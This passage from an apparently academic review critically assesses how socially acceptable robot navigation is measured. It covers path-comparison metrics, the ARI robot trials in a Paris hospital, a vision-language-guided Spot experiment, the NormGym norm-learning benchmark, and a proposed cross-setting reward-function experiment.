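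Researchers can also compare the robot's path with a human's. The ACME team scored navigation models by the distance between their planned paths and the paths that human-driven robots took. This captures habits that nobody thought to write down, but it can penalise a good alternative. Suppose the human driver passed a bystander 1 metre to the right. A robot that passes 1 metre to the left is 2 metres off at that point, while a robot that drives straight into the bystander is only 1 metre off. People may also want a robot to behave differently from a person. Francis and colleagues suggest that even two robots may need to behave differently, because a delivery robot should arguably keep further from people than a robot that guides them.

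Questionnaires avoid these problems by asking people directly. But the answers depend on who responds, and they reflect opinions of the whole robot, including its voice and looks. Alyassi and colleagues consider such feedback impractical to standardise and suggest judging comfort from body language or facial expressions instead. This seems premature for hospitals and care homes. In *Lessons Learnt from Deploying ARI in Residential Care*, Cooper and Ferro (2022) found emotion recognition on ARI, a wheeled humanoid robot, too unreliable to guide its behaviour. Even a system that recognised expressions perfectly would need to determine whether a nurse's frown was caused by the robot or by something else, such as a phone call.

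Alyassi and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, laboratory studies and field studies. In a field study, a robot moves among members of the public who have received no instructions. Field studies are the most informative about social norms, because people who have agreed to take part in an experiment may tolerate behaviour that would irritate them at work.

### The SPRING trials in a Paris hospital

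The EU project SPRING, which partly funded Ballou and colleagues' work, tested the robot ARI with patients at the Broca day hospital in Paris. Patients go there when doctors suspect dementia, often with a relative or friend, and spend much of the day waiting between appointments. The robot was meant to give them information and light distraction.

*Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues, 2024) reports two waves of trials with 63 people in total. Patients had to be at least 60 and could not have severe cognitive impairment. Each participant stood in front of the 1.65-metre-tall robot and talked with it in French for five to ten minutes. One researcher helped the participant, and another monitored the robot from a tablet.

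Participants then filled in two standard questionnaires. One measures acceptability on a scale from 6 to 30, with 25 as the threshold for a finished consumer product. The other measures usability out of 100, with a threshold of 72.

| | First wave (May–July 2023) | Second wave (September 2023–January 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15 | 33 |
| Companions | 5 | 10 |
| Acceptability, patients | 14.7 | 20.7 |
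| Acceptability, companions | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Acceptability, everyone | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| Usability, patients | 45.5 | 56.8 |
| Usability, companions | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Usability, everyone | 47.9 | 57.0 |

Between the waves, the team gave the robot a large language model for conversation and tuned its speech recognition. They attribute the higher scores to these changes. This is plausible because people in the first wave had been frustrated that the robot misunderstood them and could discuss only a few topics. But the second wave had different participants, and the team changed several things at once, so the trials can't isolate the cause. The rise in acceptability was statistically significant overall and among patients, but not among companions. The rise in usability was not significant for either group.

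Alameda-Pineda and colleagues conclude that patients and companions find such a robot useful and acceptable. The scores support a weaker claim, because even those from the second wave were well below both thresholds, though this is understandable for a prototype. The sample is also probably biased in the robot's favour, since some people refused to take part when they first saw it, put off by its size or by ethical concerns.

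The interview responses were mixed too. Participants generally saw some use for the robot, and one thought it "could really lighten some tasks", but another did not find it suitable for hospitals. Many worried about who would see their data and whether robots would replace staff.

These results do not show whether the robot moved appropriately. The hospital's ethics approval confined the trials to a side room of under 20 square metres, so that patients who did not want to meet the robot would not feel left out. Navigation there was trivial, and Alameda-Pineda and colleagues state that they did not evaluate social navigation.

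The robot's movement did not come from RL either. ARI used *model predictive control*, which works as follows:

1. The controller predicts where different motor commands would take the robot over the next two seconds.
2. It gives each prediction a cost, which is high near obstacles and inside the social space of a person or group. The shape of that space depends on which way people face, how they are moving and whether they are sitting.
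3. It carries out the first command of the cheapest plan, takes new measurements and starts again.

Alameda-Pineda and colleagues chose this controller over learned ones, such as those trained with RL, because they considered it safer around vulnerable people and easier to understand and adjust. They also programmed the robot's gaze and gestures by hand. Ballou and colleagues trained two social skills in simulation, gaze and navigation, but neither was learned here, so the trials did not test an adapted reward function. They do show the kind of controller such a method has to compete with, one in which a designer who wants more distance in a care home can enlarge the social space directly.

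In late 2021, Cooper and Ferro had tried ARI in a second kind of setting, a care residence in Mallorca. Five older adults used it for games, menus and video calls, and mostly liked it, though people generally found it too big and some disliked its moving eyes. In residents' own homes, carpets and narrow corridors limited the robot to a fixed route, and people were reluctant to move their furniture. The robot had different software and different jobs in Paris and Mallorca, so we can't tell from the results how the setting changes what people want from it.

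### Recognising norms that nobody has stated

In both places, developers decided in advance how ARI should behave. Fang and colleagues instead tested whether Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, could infer appropriate social behaviour from camera images. Spot's planner generates three to six safe paths and draws them on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks the one that best fits common social conventions. This model was trained on 4,851 images labelled by GPT-4o, a larger model. It is faster than GPT-4o but still responds with a delay, so the robot uses its choice as a guide and a separate controller avoids people in the meantime.

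The researchers staged four scenes, in which the robot was supposed to:

- keep clear of somebody cleaning a glass wall from a ladder, in case they fell;
- avoid passing between two people who were walking and talking;
- stay out of the line between a photographer and the person posing;
- go round a queue at a vending machine without cutting in.

They ran their method and five others three times in each scene, 72 runs in total. With their method, the robot never entered a zone they had marked off limits, and in the ladder scene it reached its goal in 28.5 seconds on average. With the method trained by reinforcement learning, the robot took about as long but spent 5.7 seconds in the danger zone and hit the ladder. Another method also uses a vision-language model but scores only the next movement. It did nearly as well in the ladder scene, but in the scene with the two people talking, the robot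 stopped and turned in front of a pedestrian and never reached its goal.

The planner was partly responsible for this result. In ten separate test scenes, predicting people's movements 2.4 seconds ahead cut the share of possible paths that crossed a group from 39% to 9%, before any model chose one.

This is good evidence that a robot can follow familiar norms without a reward component for each. But the actors followed instructions, and the researchers decided what the robot should do and where the forbidden zones lay. They used these zones to reduce the need for surveys, so the experiment does not show whether the people in the scenes were comfortable. The model also receives only the current image and can miss the end of a long queue. And because it learned what most people consider polite, it cannot detect when a particular ward has different norms.

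*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models can learn such local customs. Its opening example is a new employee at a care home who has to pick up unwritten rules about where to walk or when to change the television channel, a problem a care robot would also face. In the test, a newcomer has an errand to run in a simulated grid, laid out as a café or a clothing store, for example, among other agents who are subject to a hidden norm. The 50 norms are arbitrary, so that a model can't recall them from its training. They concern where one may go, how or when one may move, how to queue, and who gets a seat or another shared resource.

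The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. Whenever any agent breaks it, a red cross appears on that agent for one step. After these 200 steps, the newcomer keeps its final belief about the norm for six new episodes, three in the same layout and three in a layout it has not seen. Over all 50 norms, this makes 300 episodes. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes its errand without breaking the norm. The table gives the results for the familiar layout.

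| Newcomer | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| RL, trained for a million steps on each norm | 8.0% or 12.7%, depending on the network |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure uses the best attempt at each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm rather than obeying it. What the models learned carried over fairly well to layouts they had not seen, where Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of episodes.

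The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from others' violations, and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to stay away from members of another group. It watched other agents make 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule without penalty, but corrected its belief only after it was penalised itself. Most human participants, by contrast, reported relying on watching others, or relying equally on that and on their own mistakes. A robot that learned like the models would have to offend people on each new ward before it behaved well there. Training a small model on some norms raised its success on other norms of the same type from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

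A real ward would be easier than NormGym in one way, because few of its norms are arbitrary and a model could guess many of them. But it would be harder in other ways because, as Li and colleagues note, real norms may change and real feedback can be unclear. NormGym's red crosses appear immediately and everyone can see them, whereas a patient who dislikes the robot may say nothing. Newer models may do better than those in the table, but for now these results suggest that it is better to ask staff for their norms than to expect the robot to work them out.

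ACME shows which real walking norms vary from place to place, which NormGym can't do because its norms are invented. Teams at eight sites in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore recorded 29.35 hours of data from robots that people steered through crowds, and 43.5 hours of pedestrians from above. People in Germany and the United States clearly tended to pass each other on the right. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left, but less consistently, especially in narrow corridors. People at all sites kept a similar amount of space in front of them in open areas, but walking speed varied more between sites than between types of space.

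A robot could therefore be right to keep left in Singapore and wrong to do so in Germany, but even in Singapore the rule would be a weak guide in a narrow corridor. Seven of the sites are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum, so the comparison doesn't cover hospitals or care homes, and differences between countries may partly be differences between buildings.

The ACME team also tested two existing navigation models on the recordings. One of them, ViNT, ended up an average of 0.85 metres from where the human-driven robot had gone, compared with 0.46 metres on a dataset it was trained on. Its error was almost as large on a third dataset, at 0.83 metres, which suggests that unfamiliar recordings explain much of the gap. The larger error on the ACME recordings therefore doesn't show that ViNT fails to recognise cultural norms.

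### A test in two real settings

None of these studies asked people in two different workplaces whether they prefer a robot with a reward function chosen for their workplace. Dance and Choi's participants clearly preferred the café robot tuned to their answers, but they saw it in only one setting. Sethuraman and colleagues drove a robot in three settings but did not ask people there to judge it, and the hospital robot in the 2008 study followed the same social norms in all its wards.

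A decisive experiment would put the same robot in a care home and an office. Using different robots would confuse the comparison, because a robot's body affects which social behaviour suits it. In the ACME recordings, for instance, operators of a robot no more than 40 centimetres tall announced its presence in a wider range of conditions than operators of one that stood 1.33 metres tall. Some of the staff in each place would first choose a reward function by comparing the robot's behaviour under several candidates. Each day, the robot would then be randomly assigned the reward function chosen there, the one chosen in the other place, or a fixed compromise on which an expert had spent just as much effort. Its errands, voice and safety limits would stay the same.

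Staff who had no part in the choice would rate the robot at the end of each day. They would notice that its behaviour changed, but neither they nor the researchers collecting the ratings would know which version was running. Residents and visitors should also rate it where they can. Observers would count how often somebody had to wait, step aside or switch the robot off, because the usual measures leave this out.

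Swapping the reward functions between settings tests whether the better one depends on the setting. If people in both places preferred the care home's version, it would be the better reward function overall, and one cautious robot could serve everywhere. If people in each place preferred their own version to the other's, the setting would matter. Adaptation would be worthwhile only if they also preferred their own version to the compromise.

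The experiment need not be large. If three in four people preferred their own version to the compromise, about 30 raters in each place would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 65% did, about 85 raters would be needed in each place, which is more people than many wards employ. Daily ratings would give a more certain estimate of each rater's preference, but they would not substitute for more raters.

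To test whether meta-RL itself helps, the researchers could compare a meta-trained policy with one that takes the weights as input, using the same reward function for both. They could do most of this in simulation, without exposing people to the worse robot. They would have to compare reward functions among people at work, though, and getting permission may be the hardest part. At Broca, a closed side room kept the robot away from anyone who had not agreed to meet it, but in a shared corridor it would also encounter staff and visitors who had not agreed.
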